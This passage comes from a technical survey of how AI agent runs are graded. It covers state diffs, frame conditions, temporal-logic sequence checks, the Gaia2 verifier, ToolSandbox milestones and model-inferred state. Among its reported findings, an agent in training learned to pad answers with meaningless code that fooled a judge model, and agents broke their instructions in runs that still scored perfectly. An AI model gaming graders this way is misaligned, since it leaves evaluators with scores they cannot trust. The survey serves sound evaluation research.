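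This form needs no separate frame condition because it covers the whole database. Yao and colleagues describe *τ-bench* as requiring the entire database to match, which conflicts with the claim by Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) in *Agent-Diff* that it checks only the target state and misses changes to unrelated data. The comparison cannot reveal a bug in a tool, however, because the bug affects both the reference and the agent's run. A mismatch between two fingerprints also doesn't show what went wrong, so the checker in *One Success Isn't Reliability* then lists the fields that differ. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent that does nothing passes any task where the correct outcome is to change nothing, such as refusing an ineligible refund.

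AppWorld uses unit tests, small pieces of code that each test one thing. Abrich describes the tests for a task in which some colleagues still owe money for a dinner, and the agent must use a payment app to request each one's share. The tests check the agent's answer, which database tables changed, and whether the existing payment requests are intact. They also use the recipient's name to match each new request to an expected share. The check on tables can catch damage elsewhere in the database, while whoever writes the tests decides how closely to inspect the tables that are supposed to change.

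That decision can leave gaps. None of the tests in the dinner task counts the new requests, so an agent that bills the same coworker twice still passes. Abrich closed this gap by adding a test that requires exactly one new request per coworker who owes money. The words "exactly one" in the first refund condition also rule out duplicates.

Pysklo and colleagues put conditions on the state diff itself, for 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each condition specifies a type of change (added, deleted or updated), a table, constraints on the fields and the number of records expected. The refund would need two:

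- One record added to the refunds table, for order 1001, with the amount 102.00.
- One record updated in the orders table, for order 1001, with the status "returned".

Their system then applies a closed-world rule, under which the task fails unless every change in the diff matches a condition or involves only ignored fields. This is probably the best of these designs for work on a database, because the rubric author writes only the expected changes and still gets a frame condition over everything else.

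In *OpenComputer*, Wei and colleagues grade each desktop task with a list of separate checks, 6.9 on average. The list catches an unwanted change only if someone has written a check for it. *OS-Omni* includes such checks for calendar tasks by specifying forbidden events as well as required ones, but they miss any unwanted change the task's author didn't anticipate.

A full comparison is difficult with desktop software because programs constantly save histories, temporary files and window positions unrelated to the task. An author can still apply a frame condition to the data relevant to the task. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older business software, compares snapshots of a dental program's database before and after the run. It accepts only the intended changes to patient records, regardless of what else happened on the computer.

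| | Whole database against a reference | Tests on selected changes | List of separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author writes | The correct write actions | The expected changes and what must stay the same | One or more checks per requirement |
| Effect of an unrequested change | The run fails | The run fails if the tests cover that part of the state | The run fails if a check looks for that change |
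| Several correct end states | One reference for each | Tests that allow alternatives | Checks that allow alternatives |
| What a failure shows | That the databases differ | Which test failed | Which check failed |

### Different routes to the same state

A condition on the final state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The refund agent can find the order by its number or by the customer's email address, read the policy twice, or ask the customer three questions before issuing the refund, and the shop's final records will be the same. Yao and colleagues rely on this to let the simulated customer phrase requests differently in every run.

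The same checks can grade agents that use different controls. Wei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 desktop tasks, once with screenshots and mouse clicks and once with typed commands and scripts. It completed 73.0% of the tasks by clicking, in 622 seconds on average, and 67.2% by typing, in 141 seconds. A grader that compared each run with a reference series of clicks could not have graded the typed runs.

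Some differences between routes do matter. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a single check on the end state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction, so an agent that asks for the order number six times would pass. The check can also miss a mistake that the agent undoes, because, as *Beyond Approved Actions* explains, two changes that cancel out leave no net difference between the initial and final states. If the refund agent refunds order 1002 and then reverses the payment, the final state may look correct, although the customer may already have received two confusing emails. The grader needs a record of events to detect a mistake like this.

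### Several acceptable end states

A task can also have more than one correct result. For example, if the customer doesn't mind whether a refund goes to a card or a gift card, either may be correct, but a single reference database contains only one of them.

Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting the simulated customer's instructions until the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one outcome. In the water bottle task, the customer would like to both return the bottle and exchange two other items, so the instructions specify that, if only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. To find remaining ambiguities, the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task with a low success rate. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to their benchmark, also reviewed simulated runs for tasks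 with more than one solution. This approach gives a clear answer key, but it takes a lot of manual work and requires customers who know exactly what they want.

Another option is to replace a single expected value with a rule. In one calendar task from *Agent-Diff*, the agent must find a time on Saturday evening when a colleague is free and schedule an event then. If the colleague were free at both 19:00 and 20:00, a condition that required a 19:00 start would reject a correct 20:00 start. A condition that the event must fall on Saturday evening and not overlap any of the colleague's appointments would accept both.

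A rubric item can also list the acceptable results, but each must be a complete combination of values. Suppose the shop offers either $102 back to the card or $120 in store credit with no fee. Two separate conditions, one accepting either amount and the other accepting either payment method, would pass a run that sends $120 to the card. The checker needs to test for "$102 and card, or $120 and store credit".

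Separate conditions save work when choices are independent. Three independent choices with two options each produce 2³ = 8 correct end states. A whole-database comparison would need eight reference states, whereas separate conditions need only three checks, each accepting two values.

### All conditions or a fraction of them

With *n* conditions, each returning 1 for true and 0 for false, there are two common ways to score a run. All-pass scoring multiplies the results, so one failure makes the score 0. Fractional scoring adds them up and divides by *n*. Pysklo and colleagues report an all-pass rate alongside a modified fractional score, in which any unrequested change reduces the task's score to zero and the frame condition earns no points of its own. The three methods treat refund runs quite differently:

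| What the agent does | Refund of $102 | Order status | Nothing else changed | All-pass | Fraction | Fraction, zero for unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the return correctly | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also refunds order 1002 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Refunds $120 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

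The plain fraction gives an idle agent a third of the points because the agent damages nothing. It also gives the agent that paid out on the wrong order the same score as the one that forgot the restocking fee.

The choice makes a large difference in published results. In the *OpenComputer* tests, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 fully completed 68.3% of tasks but earned an average reward (the fraction of checks passed) of 88.4% in the same runs. The average reward includes partial credit for the 31.7% of tasks that GPT-5.4 did not complete. If it passed a fraction *x* of the checks on those tasks, then 0.683 + 0.317*x* = 0.884, so *x* is about 0.63. The last column below gives *x* for five agents.

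| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Average reward | Implied share of checks passed on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 76.6% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.8% | 70.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 37.0% | 25% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 10.9% | 38.1% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 3.9 points on completed tasks but by 11.8 points on average reward, because it gets much further on the tasks it fails. Gemini 3 Flash completes more tasks than EvoCUA-8B but has a slightly lower average reward.

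An average reward is also a poor measure of how many tasks an agent completes. If an agent had an independent 88.4% chance of passing each check, it would complete about 42% of tasks with seven checks (0.884⁷). GPT-5.4 completed a much larger share, which suggests that its failed checks were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Another agent with the same average could complete far fewer tasks if its failures were spread evenly.

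The results from Pysklo and colleagues show similar reversals under their modified fraction. Without documentation for the apps, Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash (74.9 versus 73.8 out of 100) but passed fewer tasks (52% versus 67%). Giving agents the relevant documentation raised the pass rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points but the fractional score by only 2.4 points, too little to rule out chance. The choice of measure could therefore change someone's decision about whether to supply the documentation.

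Part of the difference may come from how the two papers combine the fractions across tasks. Wei and colleagues average the tasks' fractions, so every task counts equally. Pysklo and colleagues divide the total number of conditions met by the total number of conditions, which gives more weight to tasks with more conditions. Suppose an agent meets both conditions of one task and four of the eight conditions of another. The first method gives (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, and the second gives 6/10 = 0.6.

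All-pass scoring is the better measure of whether an agent can work unsupervised, since a shop gains little from a correct refund if the agent also pays out on another order. Fractional scores are more useful for diagnosis and training. If an agent fails all 64 attempts at a task, all-pass scoring gives every attempt a zero, so training can't favor the attempts that came closest. But a fractional score depends on how the rubric's author divides the requirements. Splitting the refund condition into separate checks for the order number, the amount and the currency would triple its weight without changing what the agent has to do.

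All-pass scoring does not have that problem, but it is more sensitive to faulty checks. If each of seven checks independently rejected 1% of correct runs, the full set would reject nearly 7% of them (1 − 0.99⁷).

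## Writing a rubric item as a condition on the sequence of actions

An agent that pays a $102 refund without checking eligibility leaves the same records as one that checks first. A checker has to read the log of tool calls to catch this fault.

Silent faults occur even in runs with perfect scores. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) used a tool called AgentPex to search for broken rules in such runs on *τ²-Bench*, which grades the final database and what the agent told the user. Many of the violations were minor. In 449 of 723 instances, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message. Its instructions forbade this, but a customer would probably not notice. In 11 others, it skipped a required calculator and did the sum itself, for example $248 + $259 = $507. That sum is correct, but an agent that adds without the calculator will eventually make a mistake. *Beyond Task Completion*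 (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a completed task that involved violations no production system should accept.

### Five kinds of condition

A sequence condition is a function of the log that returns true or false. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each step of the log as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position. With a timestamp added, this is enough to write the main kinds of condition:

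| Kind | Condition for the refund |
|---|---|
| An action must occur | The log contains an eligibility check on order 1001. |
| An action must never occur | The log contains no refund call for any other order. |
| One action must come before another | Every refund call for order 1001 follows an eligibility check on that order that returned "eligible". |
| An action must use an earlier result | The payment number in the refund call is the one that the order lookup returned. |
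| An action must fall within a time window | The refund call comes no more than 60 seconds after the customer confirms the return. |

The second condition catches an agent that refunds order 1002 and then reverses the payment. The third mentions the result of the check because an agent could run the check, read "not eligible" and pay anyway. In Python, it might look like this:

```python
def checked_before_refund(log):
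    eligible = False
    for call in log:
        if call["args"].get("order") != "1001":
            continue
        if call["tool"] == "check_eligibility":
            eligible = call["result"] == "eligible"
        if call["tool"] == "issue_refund" and not eligible:
            return False
    return True
```

The function goes through the log in order, stores the latest eligibility result and returns false if it reaches a refund call without a preceding "eligible". It also returns true for an agent that does nothing, since a run with no refunds contains no unchecked refund. The rubric therefore also needs a condition that the refund exists.

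Elkoussy and Perez ran into the same problem with a condition on answers about code. The condition required every file path, identifier and number in an answer to appear in some tool result. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers passed, but most of the extra passes were refusals, which contained nothing to check.

The author also has to decide how to treat calls that the agent sends in the same step. If the eligibility check and the refund go out together, the log may list the check first, even though the agent requested the refund before it could read the check's result. A checker should treat such calls as unordered and fail the run.

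Linear temporal logic, a computer science notation from the 1970s, can express conditions like these. Elkoussy and Perez base their rule language on it. G means "always" and F means "eventually", so G(refund → F message) requires a message to the customer at some point after every refund. The basic order condition, ¬refund W check, means that no refund occurs before the first check. It also holds if neither ever happens.

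Some of these conditions can be decided before the run ends. An agent breaks the order condition as soon as it tries to issue a refund without the required check, so the software around the agent can block the call before any money moves. A condition like "The agent must message the customer" can only fail once the run is over. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, blocking a forbidden call once with a warning raised compliance for five of seven models.

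### Reading and writing

A read action, such as looking up an order, leaves the environment unchanged, unlike a write action. Grading schemes that compare a run with a reference solution often constrain only the writes. The reference actions are writes in both *τ-bench* and *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). Both benchmarks leave out reads because different lookups can lead to the same correct writes. For example, an agent that has to message everyone in a team can search for each name or list all contacts and pick out the right ones.

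In the refund example, this exemption would let an agent pass without checking eligibility, because the check is a read. An evaluator who cares about the check can require that particular read and ignore the others, or redesign the tool so that each check saves a dated record in the shop's database, which turns the check into a write.

### The Gaia2 verifier

*Gaia2* has 1,120 scenarios set in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Time passes while the agent thinks, and events such as incoming emails happen regardless of what it is doing. For each scenario, human annotators specify the smallest set of write actions that completes the task and the dependencies among them. Messages to the user count as write actions.

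The dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows between actions that never loop back. Suppose the refund agent must email a return label and close the support ticket after paying the $102. The graph would have one arrow from the refund to the label and another from the refund to the ticket. The agent must pay the refund first but can do the other two actions in either order.

The verifier compares a run with the graph as follows:

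1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool, and the counts must equal those in the reference. An agent that sends two emails where the reference has one fails at once.
2. It sorts the required actions so that each comes after those it depends on, and looks for a matching action by the agent for each one. The match must use the same tool, and no agent action can match two required ones.
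3. It compares the arguments. Identifiers must be identical, so a reply must go to the right email. For free text such as the body of a message, a judge model receives the user's task and both versions, and decides whether they are equivalent under guidelines written for that tool.
4. It confirms that everything the action depends on has already matched an earlier action by the agent.
5. If the reference specifies a delay of more than one second, it checks the timing. The agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, measured from the action or event before it. If a user wants a cab ordered when colleagues have not replied after three minutes, the order must come between 175 and 205 seconds after the message to them.

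The run passes if every required action has a match. Some scenarios have several turns, with new requests or events that depend on the agent having handled the previous turn correctly. In these scenarios, the verifier grades each turn as it ends and starts the next only if the agent passes.

The equal counts in step 1 work like a frame condition, because any extra write fails the run. They also catch mistakes that the agent later undoes, such as putting a calendar event in the wrong place.

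To test the verifier, they hand-labelled 450 runs from agents built on various models. They also gave the runs to a simple judge-only baseline, which used one prompt containing all the agent's actions and all the criteria, including the dependencies and timing. Both graders used Llama 3.3 70B. Precision is the share of passed runs that deserved to pass, and recall is the share of deserving runs that passed. The last two columns are estimates from the published figures, which imply that about 140 of the 450 runs deserved to pass.

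| Grader | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 | About 100 | About 24 |
| Gaia2 verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | About 1 | About 7 |

Kappa was roughly 0.43 for the judge model and 0.95 for the verifier. Nearly half of the runs that the judge model passed were failures. Both used the same criteria and the same underlying model, so the gap must come from how the work was divided. In the verifier, code did the counting, matching and ordering, and the model only compared short pieces of text.

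The test has two weaknesses. First, the labels recorded the verdict that the verifier was expected to give, so the 0.98 shows how faithfully the verifier applies its own rules and is weaker evidence of whether a user would have been satisfied. Second, the baseline was a single prompt to a model from 2024. Froger and colleagues also ran the verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and agreement was 0.96 with each, but they report no results for either model judging on its own. A current frontier model as the baseline would probably narrow the gap, but it is unclear by how much.

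The judge model remained the easiest part of the verifier to exploit. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with long strings of meaningless code, which the judge accepted. This happened on search tasks, where the only required write is the final message to the user, so the grade depends almost entirely on the judge's assessment of that message. Adding a check on the message's style stopped the exploit.

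### Required and forbidden events in ToolSandbox

An older benchmark from Apple can require reads as well. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, define "milestones", events that must happen during a run, and "minefields", events that must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. It has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
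2. The agent calls the contact search with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the send tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

Two of these are conditions on state and two are on tool calls. The contact search only reads data. The benchmark saves a snapshot of the databases at every turn, so a milestone can describe a state that exists only in the middle of a run.

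Each milestone has a similarity function that gives every turn a value from 0 to 1. The grader tries the possible ways of assigning milestones to turns, keeps those that respect the required order, and takes the one with the highest average similarity. The final score is

score = (best average over milestones) × (1 if no minefield matches, otherwise 0).

A single forbidden event therefore cancels all credit. Lu and colleagues mainly use minefields for impossible tasks. In one of these, the agent must work out how far away a date is but has no tool that gives the current time, so any call to the date-difference tool must contain an invented time. GPT-4 made the call with an invented time and scored 0.

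Weak agents can score well on impossible tasks by doing very little. In the 2024 tests, a small Mistral model scored 76.8 out of 100 on these tasks but 29.8 overall, while GPT-4o scored 42.0 on them and 73.0 overall. Lu and colleagues attribute the small model's high score to its failure to make tool calls when it should.

A milestone can also refer to another milestone. One function for this requires a later call to use a value from an earlier call's result. Another checks that a given database did not change between two events. In the refund example, it could confirm that nobody altered the order's price between the lookup and the payment.

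Because milestone scores are averaged, they are a poor safeguard for mandatory steps. Suppose the refund task has four milestones: the lookup, the eligibility check, the payment and the message. An agent that skips the check and does everything else perfectly scores 0.75. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which uses the benchmark, follows earlier work in counting any score above 0.55 as a success, so this run would pass. The evaluator should make any mandatory step a separate pass-or-fail item.

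### Scoring one transition at a time

Rules can also grade each step of a run separately. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by scoring each transition, which consists of the state before an action, the action and the state after it. Of the runs sampled from a small, untrained agent, 96.5% failed, so a reward based only on the outcome gave the agent almost nothing to learn from. But people and a judge model found something useful in 72.2% of the actions in the failed runs.

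A language model writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark before training starts, five in each of three categories. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rules cover events like these:

- **Evidence:** the action reveals a relevant fact, such as a product page showing that a shirt comes in the requested blue.
- **Execution:** the action completes part of the task, such as selecting the requested size.
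- **Invalidity:** the action fails, for example because the agent clicked a button that isn't on the page.

Code then fills in the details of each task, such as the color and size, and applies the rules to every transition without calling a model again. If the observable facts don't show whether a rule applies, the rule returns 0.

Zhang and colleagues turn these results into two rewards. The first adds points each time the agent meets a rule for evidence or execution and subtracts points each time it takes an invalid action. An agent could earn this reward repeatedly by reopening the same useful page, so it receives the second reward only when a run satisfies a rule for the first time. The total is 0.2 times the first reward plus 0.8 times the second, and the agent also receives the usual reward for the final outcome.

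A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 75.0% for a standard method that uses only the outcome and 80.3% for the best of the other methods tested. This improvement is only indirect evidence that the individual verdicts are right, because training can work even when many verdicts are wrong, as long as the verdicts are right on average.

This design is also less suited to pass-or-fail grading. In the refund task, an agent that skipped the eligibility check would lose the points for the check but still earn the points for the payment. A rule could penalize the payment itself only if the state included whether the agent had already done the check.

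### Legitimate alternative routes

Many practitioners distrust sequence conditions because agents often find valid routes that the rubric's author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that checking for specific tool calls in a fixed order was "too rigid" and made tests brittle, and recommends usually grading what the agent produced instead. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against requiring a fixed tool sequence on complex tasks, and suggests checking the outcome more loosely, for instance with a judge model.

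Elkoussy and Perez's results show how large this problem can be. They gave seven models tasks built from simple arithmetic tools and took the required order of calls from a reference run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order. They present this as a gap between correct answers and proper procedure, and suggest that models take shortcuts by skipping calls or batching calls that should run one after another.

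Skipping calls can't explain much of DeepSeek's result, because it also passed 95.0% of the checks on the number of calls and 96.1% of those on exact arguments. It mostly made the right calls with the right values, but in a different order or in batches. That may do no harm with arithmetic tools, but in the refund task, sending the eligibility check and the payment together would be a serious fault. A low score for order is therefore hard to interpret until someone has established which parts of the order matter.

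A partial order is much less rigid than a fixed sequence. If a task has five independent writes, a fixed sequence accepts only one of the 5! = 120 possible orders, while a graph with no arrows between them accepts all 120. Ignoring reads makes the check more flexible still, since agents look things up in very different ways. The Gaia2 verifier uses a partial order and ignores reads, and its recall of 0.95 means it failed about 5% of the runs labelled as good. The judge model, which practitioners often recommend as the flexible option, failed 17% of them.

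But the verifier still rejects a different write that serves the same purpose. If the reference uses the Chats app and the agent sends the same text through Messages, the run fails. Because the counts must be equal, the verifier would also reject one email to two people where the reference has two separate emails. Froger and colleagues rely on tasks that state the user's preferences precisely enough to leave only one correct set of writes. That is feasible in a benchmark but harder with real customers, who rarely say which app they want an agent to use. Because the labels followed the verifier's intended verdicts, the 5% may not include such cases.

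Grading only the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem either. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in *τ²-Bench* where Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

Sequence conditions also take a lot of work to write. For *ToolSandbox*, one expert wrote each scenario, another tried to complete it in the agent's place, and at least four rounds of tests with models followed. Lu and colleagues say the effort of writing milestones, especially mandatory intermediate ones, is an obstacle to expanding the benchmark.

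Order conditions are costly and rigid, so a rubric should include few of them, and each should be tested by asking what would go wrong if the agent reversed the steps. If the refund agent pays before it checks eligibility, the shop may lose $102 it did not owe. If the agent reads the returns policy before it looks up the order, nothing goes wrong, so the rubric should allow either sequence.

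## Obtaining the state by reading the system or by having a model infer it

A checker for the refund task needs values to test, such as the refund's amount, the order's status and the result of the eligibility check. Code can read these values from the shop's own systems, or a model can infer them from the trajectory. Reading them directly is more reliable, but evaluators don't always have a system that code can read.

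### Reading the system directly

If the state is in a database, code reads it with a query. This one returns every refund for order 1001:

```sql
SELECT id, amount FROM refunds WHERE order_id = '1001';
```

Code that reads documents and spreadsheets needs a parser for each file format. Some values exist only in a running program's memory, so the code has to request them through an interface the program provides. The software around the agent records the tool calls, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

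Desktop software needs all of these methods. In OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues give each of 33 applications a set of inspection endpoints, an average of 17.7 per application. Each endpoint is a command that reports one part of the application's state as structured data. Some endpoints return values, while others test a value and return the result. The endpoints reach browsers through a debugging interface and LibreOffice through its programming interface. If a program keeps its settings or history in a small database file, the endpoints query that file, and in other cases they parse the saved document. In one task, the agent has to turn a piano piece into a quartet in the notation program MuseScore. The checks include whether the saved score has exactly four parts and exactly four staccato marks.

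Direct reading still fails if the code reads the state at the wrong time or from the wrong place. Some applications hold changes in memory until someone saves them, so OpenComputer attempts a final save in those applications before running the checks. The checker for the photo program darktable looked for tag names in one database file, but the program now stores them in another. The query failed, and the checker marked four of ten requirements as unmet although the agent had met all ten.

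Some requirements are hard to read from the state. A Draw.io file lists shapes, labels and connectors, but code can't always determine whether an arrow visibly joins the two intended boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one requirement of this kind and left them out of the benchmark.

### The cost of a readable system

Reading the state directly can take a lot of work if the evaluator first has to build the system. Chuang and colleagues cite AppWorld, whose developers report writing about 60,000 lines of code for the simulated apps, another 40,000 for the benchmark and about 1,800 unit tests, over 14 months. *ProST* (2025), which uses AppWorld to test small models, puts the number of apps at nine, or about 6,700 lines per app. The unit tests check that the apps work, while separate, manually written assertions are used to grade the agents.

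Those 60,000 lines implement the apps, so an evaluator whose apps already exist doesn't need them. For example, a shop with a test copy of its order system only has to write the queries that read its state.

Models have also made environments much cheaper to build since AppWorld appeared in 2024. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 environments with working databases, at about $57 per hundred. The environments average about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools each, which makes them much smaller than AppWorld, and they are probably less dependable. To save money, Wang and colleagues tolerated errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage of generation. A judge model makes the final decision on each run, partly because a generated environment can fail in the middle of a task.

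*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act for patients, keeps the state in code even though the agent makes its requests in ordinary language. Each party the agent contacts has a hidden menu of facts, documents, operations and forms. A model matches each request to items on the menu, and code decides the result and updates the state. A model writes the reply, and a separate model call checks the reply against the result. The model that matches requests can still pick the wrong item, but it can't alter the records by making something up.

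### PayPal's inferred state

Chuang and colleagues do without a readable system. Their method, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, can even test an agent while its tools are still under development, because models play the tools. For the refund task, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator writes a scenario with five parts. These are the user's goal (to return the item), the facts the user knows (the order number), the starting facts in the shop's system (a price of $120, a 15% fee and the status "delivered"), the expected final state (a refund of $102 and the status "returned") and the expected behavior (the agent tells the customer the amount).
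2. One model plays the customer, and others play the tools. When the agent requests a refund, the tool model bases its reply on the starting facts and the current inferred state. The reply is structured data that includes whether the request succeeded.
3. After each tool step, a model called the state tracker infers the current state from the whole trajectory so far. Lookups leave the state unchanged. A write changes it only if the tool reported success, so a refund call that returned an error doesn't count.
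4. At the end, a judge model receives the final inferred state, the trajectory and the scenario. It decides whether the agent completed the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault. A second judge looks for information that the simulated user or tools invented.

To keep mistakes from accumulating, the tracker infers the state from the full trajectory each time instead of editing its previous answer. Mistakes can still spread through the tool models, which read the inferred state. If the tracker wrongly records that the shop has already refunded order 1001, the tool model may refuse the refund, and that refusal becomes part of the trajectory. When Chuang and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o as the tracker, the rate of invented tool information rose from 1.3% to 3.6%.

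The expected and inferred states are both structured, so code could compare their refund amounts, but a model still makes the final comparison. Because that model also receives the trajectory, its verdict need not follow from the two states. Chuang and colleagues call the method "verifiable" because people can audit the states and the scenario. An auditor can see whether the tracker or the judge made a mistake, but the judge can still be inconsistent or biased.

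### How accurate the tracker and the judge were

Three people reviewed 50 inferred states, each from just after a tool call, and by majority vote found 46 (92%) correct. The reviewers mostly agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa = 0.86). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 81% to 97%. Chuang and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 calls were writes. After a lookup, the tracker only has to repeat the previous state, so a sample with many lookups would make the tracker look more accurate than it is.

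They describe agreement between people and the judges as above 90%. Their detailed results give the share of conversations in which two experts and the judge all chose the same label:

| What they labelled | All three agreed |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent completed the goal | 82.7% |
| Whether a tool invented information | 94.7% |
| Whether the simulated user invented information | 94.7% |

The average of the three is 90.7%, which may be where "above 90%" comes from. But an agent's score depends on the first row. Three-way agreement is a strict measure, because it also falls when the two experts disagree with each other. Even so, 82.7% on a yes-or-no label means that the judge matched an individual expert at most 91.3% of the time on average, and that much only if the experts never both disagreed with it.

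The percentages also don't fit the stated sample of 50 conversations, since 82.7% of 50 is 41.35. They would fit 75 conversations, with agreement on 62 and 71. They would also fit 50 conversations if they are averages over the three pairs of graders, with agreement in 124 and 142 of the 150 pairwise comparisons. In that case, all three graders would have agreed on goal completion in only 37 of the 50 conversations, or 74%.

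The two figures of 94.7% are weak evidence that the second judge can detect invented information, because it reported any in only about 1% of runs. If that rate is right, a judge that never reported any would still agree with an accurate expert about 99% of the time.

### Scores and rankings under different models

Chuang and colleagues tested five agents on 51 scenarios, ten times each, and then repeated the test with other models in the supporting roles. In the default setup, one OpenAI model played the user and the tools, tracked the state and judged the result. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent completed the goal:

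| Agent | Default | GPT-5 simulates and tracks, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 |

In the second setup, every agent's score was 5 to 12 points lower than in the first. If a company required an 80% completion rate, GPT-5 would pass in the first and third setups and fail in the second. But the five agents ranked in the same order in all three. The results therefore support using the method to rank agents, at least when their scores are this far apart, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which models produced it.

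The gaps between agents were less stable than their order. The fine-tuned Qwen3-30B led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.3 points in the default setup and by 9.4 points when Gemini ran everything. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-30B's score by 11.7, 18.1 or 15.4 points, depending on the setup. A developer could conclude from any one setup that the training helped, but could not tell how much it helped.

Gemini was the judge in both the second and third setups, yet scores were 5 to 11 points higher when it also simulated the user and tools and tracked the state, so the judge alone can't explain these differences. Each setup required new conversations, and the agents may have faced easier or harder ones. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the grading. To do that, each setup would have to grade the same trajectories.

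### Predicting what a tool changes

Models can be much worse at working out how a tool call changes the state than at recognizing that it changes nothing. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full state before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. It then compared their predictions with the results of running the tool.

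| Type of call | Resulting state exactly right |
|---|---|
| No change to the state (100 calls) | 99% to 100% |
| Any change to the state (300 calls) | 10% to 23% |
| One change | 36% to 72% |
| Five changes | 0% to 4% |

Letting the models reason before they answered raised the range for calls with any change only to between 19% and 25%.

This test is harder than state tracking because the models did not receive the tool's real reply, as a tracker does, and because a single wrong value, even an unpredictable timestamp, made the whole state wrong. But only about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved timestamps or other values set at run time. In those failures, the models also left out 68% to 79% of the records or fields that the tool had added. In one case, a call to return equipment also created a log record, which most of the models omitted.

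A tool's reply may not show such side effects, so a parser that reads only the trajectory can miss them. PayPal's test has no real database behind the tool replies, so it cannot contain these hidden changes, and the tracker's 92% may not hold for real software.

### Extracting facts from a written answer

Sometimes the agent's only output is text, so there is no database to query. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 web research tasks in which the agent writes an answer with links to its sources. In one task, the user wants five pieces of furniture within a budget.

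A Python script for each task calls OpenAI's o4-mini in two roles. The Extractor turns the answer into named fields, such as a wardrobe's name, price and link. The Verifier then makes yes-or-no decisions one at a time. For example, it uses the linked page's text and a screenshot to decide whether the page supports the stated price.

The Extractor's prompt tells it to copy information exactly, to return "null" if something is missing, and never to invent a link. Otherwise, it might supply a price that the agent omitted, and the agent would get credit for it. The researchers also save the cited pages before grading, so a later price change doesn't affect the verdict.

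The Verifier is still a judge model, though it answers narrow questions. Its instructions give "1+1=2" as an example of a simple check, which code could do without error.

A human evaluator repeated 720 of the Verifier's decisions and disagreed with 35. An experienced developer of the grading scripts reviewed those 35 with the evaluator, and they attributed 27 to mistakes by the evaluator and one to conflicting sources. The other seven, about 1% of the 720 decisions, were errors by the grading system. Four of them occurred because the relevant text was hidden in a collapsed section of a web page. This error rate is low, but the developer reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistake that the Verifier and the evaluator both made would have gone unnoticed. The study also doesn't report the Extractor's errors separately.

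### Code that summarizes and a model that judges

The roles can also be reversed, so that code condenses the record and a model judges the summary. In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this at PayPal to sort about 148,000 records of AI coding sessions before using them as training data. They classify each session by the kind of work it contains and do not grade how well the assistant did it.

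A fixed script reduces each session to a short description. It includes the first 200 characters of the request, the numbers of turns, tool calls and errors, the tools used, the types of file involved, and whether anyone ran tests or saved the code to version control. A small model then answers three questions about the session. This costs about $0.06 per thousand sessions, compared with $6.30 for a frontier model.

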